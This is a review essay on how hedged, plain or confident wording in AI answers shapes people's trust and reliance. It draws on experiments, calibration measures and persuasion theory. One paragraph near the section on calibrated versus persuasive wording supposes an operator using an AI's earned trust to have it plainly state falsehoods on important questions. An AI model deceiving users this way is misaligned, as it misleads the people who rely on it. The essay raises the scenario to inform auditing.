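The most consistent finding in research on AI wording is that hedges usually make people less willing to accept an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from an AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. Participants could also follow its links or search the internet.

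One group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, the researchers replaced that opening in half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or general ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The rest of the answer stayed the same. A final group saw no AI answers, so its responses show how often people would have agreed with the AI by chance or from their own research.

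| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only first-person hedges produced statistically significant differences from the group with plain answers. Within the group that saw general hedges, however, agreement fell from 84.7% for plain answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

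One possible explanation is that "It's unclear" casts doubt on one answer, while "I'm not sure" also casts doubt on the system. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their intention to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers and 3.36 for those who saw general hedges. If they had come to trust all its answers less, the contrast between its hedged and plain answers would shrink. Participants would then be treating wording as evidence of reliability. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the difference between the two kinds of hedge may be partly due to chance.

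Some people also responded to the hedges by looking elsewhere for information. In the first-person group, participants reported relying on their own internet searches for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. In their comments, 13 people wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search, and 11 wrote that it had prompted them to check the AI's links. A hedge can therefore make people work harder on a question, much as the surprise account predicts, although searching for another source is different from weighing the AI's arguments.

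A later experiment used a puzzle in which one partner told another where to place the pieces. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how 210 people judged the second partner's moves after reading its messages. Different groups saw different kinds of message, and one group could also see the board:

| Condition | Perceived correctness of moves (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
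|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| More detailed message | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 30.1% |

People who read hedged messages accepted nearly as few wrong moves as people who could see the board. They also distinguished correct moves from wrong ones better than people who read generic messages, so they were not simply more likely to reject any move. They may have examined the moves more carefully, or the hedges may have appeared more often beside wrong moves. Detail made Wu and colleagues' answers more persuasive but reduced acceptance here, probably because a description of a move gives people something to check, and most of these moves were wrong.

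The choice of hedge matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
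| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received about 25 judgements. With a sample that small, the difference between "sure" and "certain" could easily be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "fairly sure" is unlikely to be. Reliance does not appear to fall for the most emphatic phrases.

These differences are far larger than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people usually agreed even with hedged answers. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance because people can reach the same answer on their own. An opening phrase may also matter less when a full explanation with sources follows it. Wu and colleagues' hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer". People relied on answers with a version of that phrase only 4% of the time in *Relying on the Unreliable*, but Wu and colleagues' hedged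 answers moved people by more than 10 points on average.

### Experiments on emphatic AI answers

There is less evidence about confident wording, and it is less consistent. In a 2025 experiment, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model. Different groups received advice worded with high, medium or low uncertainty. The group that received medium-uncertainty advice trusted the model more, was more satisfied and performed better than the other two, whether or not the model was accurate.

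This experiment seems to support the finding that plain answers work best, but the support is not fully independent because Wu and colleagues took their patterns for hedges and emphatic phrases from it. Any problem with those phrases could have affected both studies. Xu and colleagues measured trust, satisfaction and success in a game, which don't show how far anyone's beliefs moved.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked more directly at scrutiny. Each of 800 participants saw one picture and short text describing a moral situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step explanation of why the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. Others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers also varied the tone, and asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed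 with the verdict and whether they would trust the system:

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone (estimated coefficient −0.49). If the confident tone had provoked resistance or made people examine the arguments more closely, they should have reported more errors.

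Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But the percentages in the table must include the sound explanations, because participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations on average and in 15.5% of sound ones. Some of the drop in reported errors may therefore come from fewer false alarms. A confident tone could make people reluctant to report any error without making them read less carefully. The researchers did find the largest effect for missing steps, which were also the hardest flaws to notice.

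Agreement barely changed with tone, which is harder to explain because the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that people who examine flawed reasoning less closely should find it more persuasive. Participants may have judged the behaviour by their own moral views and paid little attention to the explanation. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Average agreement was highest with the neutral tone, as in Wu and colleagues' results, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

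An AI's certainty might affect how sure people feel even when it doesn't change their answers. Kim and colleagues found that people were slightly less confident in their own final answers when the AI hedged. With first-person hedges, for example, their confidence fell from 4.42 to 4.26 out of 5. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar difference in an experiment with about 200 people. Their confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low.

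Both results fit the idea that a confident AI makes people more confident, but neither shows self-validation. To show that, researchers would have to ask people how much they trusted their individual thoughts, then test whether that trust made them rely more on those thoughts. In the 2026 experiment, the AI may also have been less certain about harder cases, and those cases would have lowered people's confidence regardless of what the AI said.

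Confident answers may also reduce trust more than tentative ones once people learn whether the answers were correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), researchers showed people chatbot responses with different indicators of confidence, including percentages, labels and wording, and later revealed whether each response was correct. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence responses and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, a very small difference (d = 0.11). This effect also can't explain why emphatic answers were less persuasive in Wu and colleagues' study, because participants there never learned which answers were correct.

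### What "medium" and "high" confidence mean

The experiments use similar labels for different kinds of wording:

| Study | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | "might", "I'm not sure" | No hedges or emphasis | "undoubtedly", "I can confidently say" |
| Xu and colleagues | Hedged wording | Plain text | Assertive wording |
| Park and colleagues | "might", "perhaps", "seems" | "likely", "suggests", or unedited wording | "definitely", "obvious", "without doubt" |
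| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but it seems like" | Plain "Yes" or "No" (the control group) | Not tested |
| Løhre and colleagues | An unsure recommendation | Not tested | A sure recommendation |

Xu and colleagues recommend "balanced expressions of uncertainty", but their successful medium condition was plain text. Their result therefore supports leaving out both hedges and emphasis rather than having an AI say "probably". Park and colleagues say in their method that their neutral tone used mild hedges such as "likely", but in their results they describe it as the explanation's original wording. "Likely" may not sound moderate either. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on "most likely" answers 84% of the time, the same rate as for "I am sure it's".

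A different problem with the high-confidence conditions is that readers may have disliked the phrasing without objecting to the confidence. "I can confidently say that it was Rio de Janeiro" is an odd reply to a simple question. Wu and colleagues had a language model insert set phrases into finished answers, so the plain versions went through one fewer round of editing than the hedged and emphatic ones, and may have read more naturally for that reason alone. Some of the emphatic markers also do more than express confidence. "Proven", for example, makes a claim about the evidence, which a reader could reasonably reject while accepting the answer.

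Some emphasis is normal in AI writing. Park and colleagues found emphatic expressions in roughly 35–50% of explanations from six models, although some of their prompts had asked the models to state how certain they were. Readers may therefore be used to words such as "clearly" but still find "I can confidently say" strange.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that expressions of uncertainty must sound authentic to seem trustworthy, and the same may be true of expressions of certainty. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive, either in the original or after a long chain of AI rewriting. They found the rewritten versions of both texts more credible and more convincing. The rewriting had made the hedged text more assertive and polished the already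 assertive one, so smoother prose may have helped regardless of how confident it sounded. The study also shows that AI editing doesn't necessarily make a text less convincing, though the AI systems here were not inserting set phrases.

To check whether the emphatic answers sounded unnatural, researchers could ask one group of readers how sure each answer seems and another how natural it sounds. They could then compare emphatic and plain answers rated equally natural. If the plain answers still persuaded people more, awkward phrasing would no longer be a good explanation, and it would be worth testing whether readers felt pressured or took the emphasis as bluster.

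## Whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy

Readers are right to take "undoubtedly" as bluster if an AI uses it as readily for wrong answers as for right ones. A well-calibrated AI's confidence matches its accuracy, so the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If an AI words 100 answers as near-certain, which a reader takes to mean 95% likely, and only 70 are right, those answers are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

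To measure calibration over many answers, researchers often group the answers by confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

If the same AI gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is zero. The error over all 200 answers is ½ × 25 + ½ × 0, or 12.5 points.

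Calibration alone doesn't tell a reader which answers to trust. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks what they call discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

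### From the model's probability to the reader's estimate

"Confidence" can refer to the probability a model assigns to an answer, the certainty its words express, or the reader's own estimate that the answer is right. These can differ from one another and from the model's accuracy. A model might give Rio a 99% probability and still say "it might be Rio". It might give London, a wrong answer, a 95% probability, and wording that matched that probability would only pass the mistake on to the reader. Or it might give Rio 60% and say "most likely", a phrase that people in *Relying on the Unreliable* trusted as much as "I am sure it's".

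A model's own probability depends on how researchers measure it. In the puzzle study *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, a model gave its moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When the researchers instead asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the calibration error fell from 44 points to 15. The models showed little of this uncertainty to the person giving the instructions. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

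### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' probabilities with users' estimates. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's ordinary explanations of its answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also much worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones:

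| Model | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each answer had a long explanation, a short one or none. Users' confidence rose with each step in expressed certainty. Wu and colleagues' finding that plain answers persuaded more than emphatic ones is compatible with this result, because "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge, not a plain statement.

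Users' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, but they got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues infer that users processed the text at a shallow level and treated length as a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students had treated the number of arguments. That may be right, but most participants also knew too little about the topics to spot a bad explanation. Someone who carefully weighed a fluent argument for a wrong answer could have become just as confident, so the result doesn't show which route produced the unjustified confidence.

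Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. Users' estimates were better calibrated in this subset, and they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better for all three models. The participants had no reason to think the wording meant anything, so people who knew it tracked the model's probability might do better still.

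### How closely the wording of recent models tracks their accuracy

Those models are now old. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how five newer open-weight models worded their answers when they weren't asked how sure they were. Each model received 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing something essential. For example, the incomplete version of a question about Geronimo was "Of which tribe was this chief?"

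The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. Their error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones, but they hedged their wrong answers about equally often in both cases. Overall, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Nearly all of these were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "generally", and hardly any were emphatic, so most errors came in roughly the tone that persuaded Wu and colleagues' participants most.

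The hedges carried some information, since the models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who would otherwise think an answer 60% likely to be right should lower her estimate to 40% if it contains a hedge, but raise it only to 64% if it doesn't. The AUC was 0.56. The researchers told the models to answer concisely and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, both of which may have reduced hedging. They did not test the strongest closed models.

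Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their standard was less strict than matching human usage, since a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people can still be informative if it always uses the word for about the same level of confidence. They estimated confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers contradicted one another.

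The models did not meet even this standard. The confidence behind a given phrase varied between sets of questions, and within one set, different phrases reflected similar levels of confidence. The ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly consistent, but partly because unhedged statements kept a stable place in it. Without those statements, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader who learns what "I think" means in a model's answers about history may therefore be misled by the same phrase in its answers about medicine.

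Models can also state their confidence as a number when someone asks for one. The table combines results on reading charts from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, on identifying the author of a text from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), and on open mathematical conjectures from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*:

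| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Identifying authors | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Identifying authors | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Resolving conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

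The study's design partly explains the gap for conjectures. The model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated, but a gap of 51 points is still very large.

Some newer models are better calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Well-calibrated confidence scores also don't help users who never ask for them and see only the wording of the answer.

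### What preference training does to tone and persuasiveness

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why chat models write overconfident explanations, but they tested neither. The first is that preference training could be the cause. Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between alternative answers. People tend to prefer long and detailed explanations, so the training may reward text that is more convincing than the probability the model assigns to its answer warrants. The rival hypothesis is that a model that has already produced an answer simply continues with text that fits it.

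Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models are well calibrated after their initial training and become more overconfident during later stages. But Tian and colleagues, cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, found that after preference training a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its raw probabilities. So preference training may distort the probabilities without destroying the information a model needs to express its uncertainty.

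The evidence on persuasiveness is more limited. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues, most of them written by versions of a small open model. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive (d = 0.30), but a further round of preference training had almost no additional effect (d = 0.03). That round favored the argument in each pair that had changed people's minds more, which is not necessarily the one users would like better, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary preference training. A direct test would compare one model's tone and effect on readers before and after ordinary preference training.

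### How readers learn from exposed errors

A reader can correct for an overconfident source if she finds out how often it is right. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an AI's near-certain answers are right 95% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time. Each right answer she confirms multiplies the odds on the lower figure by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Each error she discovers multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, or 6. If she checks ten answers and finds three errors, the odds become

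(0.70/0.95)⁷ × (0.30/0.05)³ ≈ 25

to one in favour of 70%, and she can treat "undoubtedly" as meaning "probably". She is still taking the peripheral route, but with a more accurate cue.

An error from a hesitant source is less informative. If a user wonders whether an AI's hedged answers are right 60% or 40% of the time, one error multiplies the odds that the figure is 40% by only 1.5. Confident sources should therefore lose more credibility when people discover their mistakes.

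*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes one involving two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake wasn't about the accident, so participants were apparently using it to judge how reliable each witness's confidence was. From later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

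Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured influence as well as credibility. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, then received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident, and was right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row. Participants learned the true weight each time. Afterwards, they rated the adviser's credibility:

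| Adviser | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

The ratings fit the earlier results, but participants' behaviour distinguished less between advisers. On average, participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers' advice and 54% of the way towards inaccurate advisers' advice, and the advisers' confidence made no reliable difference. Participants rated the confident, inaccurate adviser lowest, but there was no clear sign that they followed that adviser less than the unconfident, inaccurate one. Exposing advisers' errors reduced their influence by about a third.

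With chatbots, the extra penalty for confident errors may be small, as the slight difference in *When Should I Trust This?* suggests.

### When errors stay hidden

Users often don't learn that an answer was wrong. A wrong train time becomes obvious at the station, but a wrong date in an essay may never come to light. Sah and colleagues examined this situation in a second study, with 377 participants. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it with lottery tickets they might earn in the task. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice:

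| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For a price | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference was not statistically significant when feedback was free, but it was in the other two conditions. Without feedback, advisers who were always wrong had as much influence as those who were always right. Participants rated confident advisers of unknown accuracy well below confident advisers they knew to be accurate, but followed advice from both equally closely.

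Participants also checked confident advisers less often. Over five photographs, they bought feedback 0.63 times on average for a confident adviser and 1.58 times for an unconfident one. At these rates, the reader in the earlier example would learn most slowly about the confident wording she most needs to discount, because she would need about 80 confident answers to collect ten checks, compared with about 32 hesitant ones.

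The errors she does notice may also be unrepresentative, because they will tend to be about subjects she already knows. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models got 34% of general questions wrong and 57% of specialist ones. Someone who judged the models by their answers to everyday questions would trust them too much on medicine or law.

Repeated use without feedback doesn't necessarily make people more careful, since Wu and colleagues' participants moved further towards the AI as the trials went on.

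### Calibrated wording and persuasive wording

The most persuasive tone is the most honest one only if every claim is equally well supported. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions in a plain tone and gets 30 wrong. If each answer moves readers by 15.6 points, the average for plain answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment, readers move towards the truth 70 times and towards a falsehood 30 times. To be calibrated, the AI has to vary its tone so that it sounds less sure of doubtful claims.

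Even ideal hedging might only reduce the harm, since hedged answers in that experiment still moved people 10.6 points. If the AI hedged exactly the 30 wrong answers, total movement towards falsehoods would fall by about a third, from 468 points to 318. If it hedged as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* did, it would hedge about seven of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones. Movement towards falsehoods would then fall by about 37 points, and movement towards the truth by about 39. These figures are rough, because Wu and colleagues' factual answers were all correct and readers may respond differently to wrong ones. But they suggest that adding hedges achieves little unless most of them are on wrong answers.

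Yona and colleagues propose that developers aim for "faithful uncertainty", where an answer's wording reflects how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. They argue that this is feasible because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas avoiding every error would require the model to have the correct facts. But a model that consistently repeats a mistake will still state it confidently. Training is also difficult, because a fixed set of examples can teach a model to write "I don't know" about facts it has learned, or to sound sure about facts it hasn't.

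Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer a uniformly decisive tone, since users may see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that an answer can flag one doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. A developer who selects wording by how much it persuades or pleases people has no reason to separate the doubtful parts from the rest.

Someone who wants to mislead people would state false claims as plainly as true ones. A record of good calibration could even help them. If an AI hedges honestly on many minor questions, its users learn to trust its plain statements, and its operator could exploit that trust by having it plainly state something false on an important question. Nobody could detect this from the wording of a single answer. An auditor would have to compare tone with accuracy over many answers, including some on subjects where the operator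 has an interest.

### When hedging leads people to reject correct answers

A hedge is useful to a reader who can turn to something more reliable than the AI's answer. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate, but the AI was wrong on half of the questions and participants could search the internet. If the AI had been right on 90% of the questions, the same reluctance to agree with it could have made participants less accurate.

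Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, and the model's was right 39% of the time. Wording that matched the probability the model assigned to its answer helped participants see which answers were doubtful, but it didn't improve their choices.

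Poorly placed hedges can make the problem worse. The hedged messages in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* worked well because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. People still accepted 74% of the correct moves. In another condition, the researchers based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good.

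Refusing to answer doubtful questions would be worse than hedging, because readers would lose many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the model hedged instead, readers would see those answers and could check the ones that mattered.

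## What explains reversals and what explains shifts

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, emphatic answers moved people's ratings towards the AI but did not detectably increase the number who changed sides. Detailed answers did both. One interpretation, based on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, is that arguments reverse people's stances, while cues only change how convinced people are. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that an "assertive tone may enhance conviction" without necessarily prompting people to change sides.

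Someone who thinks London hosted the 2016 Olympics presumably needs a reason to change their mind, such as the result of the host-city vote, whereas someone who already leans towards Rio may need only reassurance.

### The case for separate causes, and the case against

The best evidence that switches and shifts have separate causes comes from two changes to a brief, hedged answer. Adding detail raised the average shift by about the same amount as replacing the hedges with emphatic phrases, but only adding detail detectably increased switches. So detail and emphasis seem to differ in more than their effect on the average shift.

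The effect of plain wording is the main problem for this account. The hedged and plain answers contained the same facts, but plain wording increased both reversals and shifts. If only arguments could reverse a stance, removing "might" shouldn't have produced more reversals. If "Rio might have beaten Madrid" is counted as a weaker argument than "Rio beat Madrid", then tone is part of the argument, and emphatic wording can't be treated as just a cue.

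Detail also increased both measures, and it can act as a peripheral cue. Since nobody measured elaboration, even perfectly separating the effects of detail and tone would not separate the central route from the peripheral route.

### Five readers who respond in the same way

A single process can raise the average shift without producing more reversals. Suppose five readers think a claim is false, with different degrees of conviction, and read an AI's answer that supports it. One version of the answer moves all five by 20 points, and a more persuasive version moves them by 24:

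| Starting score | After a move of 20 | After a move of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +15 | +19 |
| −15 | +5 | +9 |
| −25 | −5 | −1 |
| −35 | −15 | −11 |
| −45 | −25 | −21 |
| **Readers who change sides** | **2** | **2** |

The average shift rises by 4 points and the number of reversals stays the same, although every reader responds in the same way to both answers. A more persuasive answer adds reversals only if it moves another reader across the midpoint. A third reader would have crossed it with a move of 26 points.

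The average shift can grow without more readers changing sides, even when readers move by different amounts. If the five ratings are probabilities and an answer multiplies everyone's odds by 4, three readers change sides and the average shift is 27.2 points. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises the average shift to 31.7 points, but still only three readers change sides.

The example also shows that a cue that moves people must sometimes reverse their position. If it never did, a reader who starts at −3 and would otherwise move five points to +2 after an emphatic answer would have to stop just short of the midpoint.

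In a large experiment, readers start almost everywhere on the scale, so larger moves should produce at least some extra reversals. Suppose that opposed readers' starting scores are spread evenly between −50 and the midpoint, and that 40% of them switch after a brief, hedged answer. Each additional point of movement then reverses two more readers in every hundred. The table compares this prediction with the switch rates that the published coefficients imply:

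| Change to a brief, hedged answer | Extra shift (points) | Switch rate if everyone moves that much further | Switch rate implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic wording | 3.42 | 47% | Below about 49% |
| Plain wording | 5.84 | 52% | 59% |
| More detail | 3.72 | 47% | 61% |

The experiment could easily have missed a rise from 40% to 47%, so the result for emphatic wording needs no special explanation. The result for plain wording also roughly fits, because the uncertainty around 59% extends down to about 50%. But detail produced more reversals than this simple account predicts, since the uncertainty around 61% extends down only to about 53%. Detail therefore seems to need more explanation than emphasis, although the calculation is rough because it assumes an even spread of starting scores and the same extra movement from readers who agree and disagree with the AI.

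### Readers who adopt the answer and readers who adjust

The readers may not all respond alike. Some may adopt the AI's answer outright, while others keep roughly their old view and adjust it a little. If a share p of readers adopt the answer and move A points on average, and the rest move s points, the average shift is

p · A + (1 − p) · s

An answer can raise this average by persuading more people to adopt it or by making the others adjust further. The figures below are invented, but the baseline gives about the same average as the experiment. They assume that adopters move 50 points and change sides, and that nobody else does:

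| Answer | Readers who adopt it | Movement of the other readers | Average shift | Reversals per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 4 points | 13.2 | 20 |
| More readers adopt it | 26% | 4 points | 16.0 | 26 |
| Other readers adjust further | 20% | 7.5 points | 16.0 | 20 |

Two answers can therefore have the same average shift and produce different numbers of reversals.

This mixture fits the result for detail fairly well. If detail only turned adjusters into adopters, each new adopter would move 50 points instead of 4, and raising the average by 3.72 points would take about 8 new adopters per 100 trials. The AI opposed the reader's initial view in about 43 of every 100 trials, so those 8 adopters would mean 19 more reversals per 100 opposed readers. A switch rate of 40% would rise to 59%, close to the 61% that the coefficient implies.

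The distribution of shifts has a second, smaller peak near 50 points, which suggests the same conclusion. Opposed readers who moved towards the AI also changed sides more than twice as often as they only weakened their view.

A single process could also produce two peaks, because Wu and colleagues plotted readers who agreed with the AI together with readers who disagreed. Suppose every reader multiplies their odds by 9 after seeing an answer. A reader who starts at 80% rises 17 points to 97%, while a reader who starts at 40% rises 46 points to 86%. To rule this out, researchers would have to plot the readers who disagreed separately, preferably using those who started from about the same score. If they still found one group near the AI's answer and another near its starting point, a mixture of two processes would be much more convincing.

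The mixture is not the two-route theory in another form, because readers could adopt the answer, or adjust slightly, by either route.

### How emphatic wording could raise the average

Readers who already agreed with the AI could account for the larger shifts after emphatic answers. They made up about 57% of trials, and moving towards the AI can't make them change sides. If emphatic wording moved each of them 6 points further and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would rise by 3.4 points, almost exactly the published estimate. Emphatic wording would then strengthen conviction, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but only among readers who already agreed with the AI.

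The average also rises if fewer people move away from the AI. When answers were brief, participants moved away in about 6 fewer trials per 100 after emphatic wording than after hedged wording. If they would otherwise have moved 15 points away in those trials, staying put would raise the average by about 1 point. Moving 15 points towards the AI would raise it by 1.9 points, more than half of the estimated effect. Detail probably worked differently, because it hardly changed how often participants moved away from hedged answers.

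The switch rate counts crossings in both directions, so a drop in moves away from the AI's side could also hide some persuasion. Suppose that in every 100 trials, emphatic wording prevents two people from crossing away from the AI's side and causes two others to cross towards it. The switch rate stays the same, but four more people end up agreeing with the AI.

Only the original data could show how much each of these explanations contributed.

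### Kruglanski and Thompson's single route

These explanations leave open whether arguments and cues work through different processes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that they don't. In their theory, the unimodel, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion using a rule they already accept.

Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, argues that governments should ban freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, so for her freon's effect is evidence for a ban. Another believes experts' opinions are correct, so for him Dr Smith's expertise is the evidence. Petty and Cacioppo would place the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route. Kruglanski and Thompson held that both went through the same steps with different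 contents. They compared arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller, which can differ in dose but relieve pain in the same way.

They examined 13 prominent studies to support their objection that earlier experiments had paired simple cues with difficult arguments. They judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all 13. The cue came before the arguments in nine studies and at the same time in the other four.

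Kruglanski and Thompson varied the length of the source information and the arguments across four experiments. Students at the University of Maryland read a proposal for a graduation exam like the one Petty and colleagues used in 1981. In the first three experiments, a man called David Whittaker supported the proposal, and his résumé presented him as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for young children. The résumé usually filled a page, but some students in the third experiment read a two-sentence summary instead. The fourth experiment had no résumé. Students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately.

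The table shows how much more the students favoured the exam, on a scale from −4 to +4, when the source was an expert or the arguments were strong. Students had less motivation to think if the exam would not affect them, and less ability if they had to remember a nine-digit number while reading:

| What the researchers varied | Less motivation or ability | More motivation or ability |
|---|---|---|
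| Expertise, one-page résumé (involvement) | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| Expertise, one-page résumé (distraction) | −0.74 | 1.45 |
| Expertise, one-page résumé (distraction, third experiment) | −1.08 | 1.86 |
| Expertise, two-sentence summary (distraction, third experiment) | 1.86 | 1.09 |
| Strength of the two short arguments (involvement) | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Strength of the six longer arguments (involvement) | 0.08 | 1.61 |

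A long résumé influenced students who were able and motivated to think, as arguments usually do. Short arguments influenced students who weren't involved, as cues usually do. This is good evidence that the length of information matters, and that the 1981 pattern doesn't depend only on whether the information describes the source or makes an argument.

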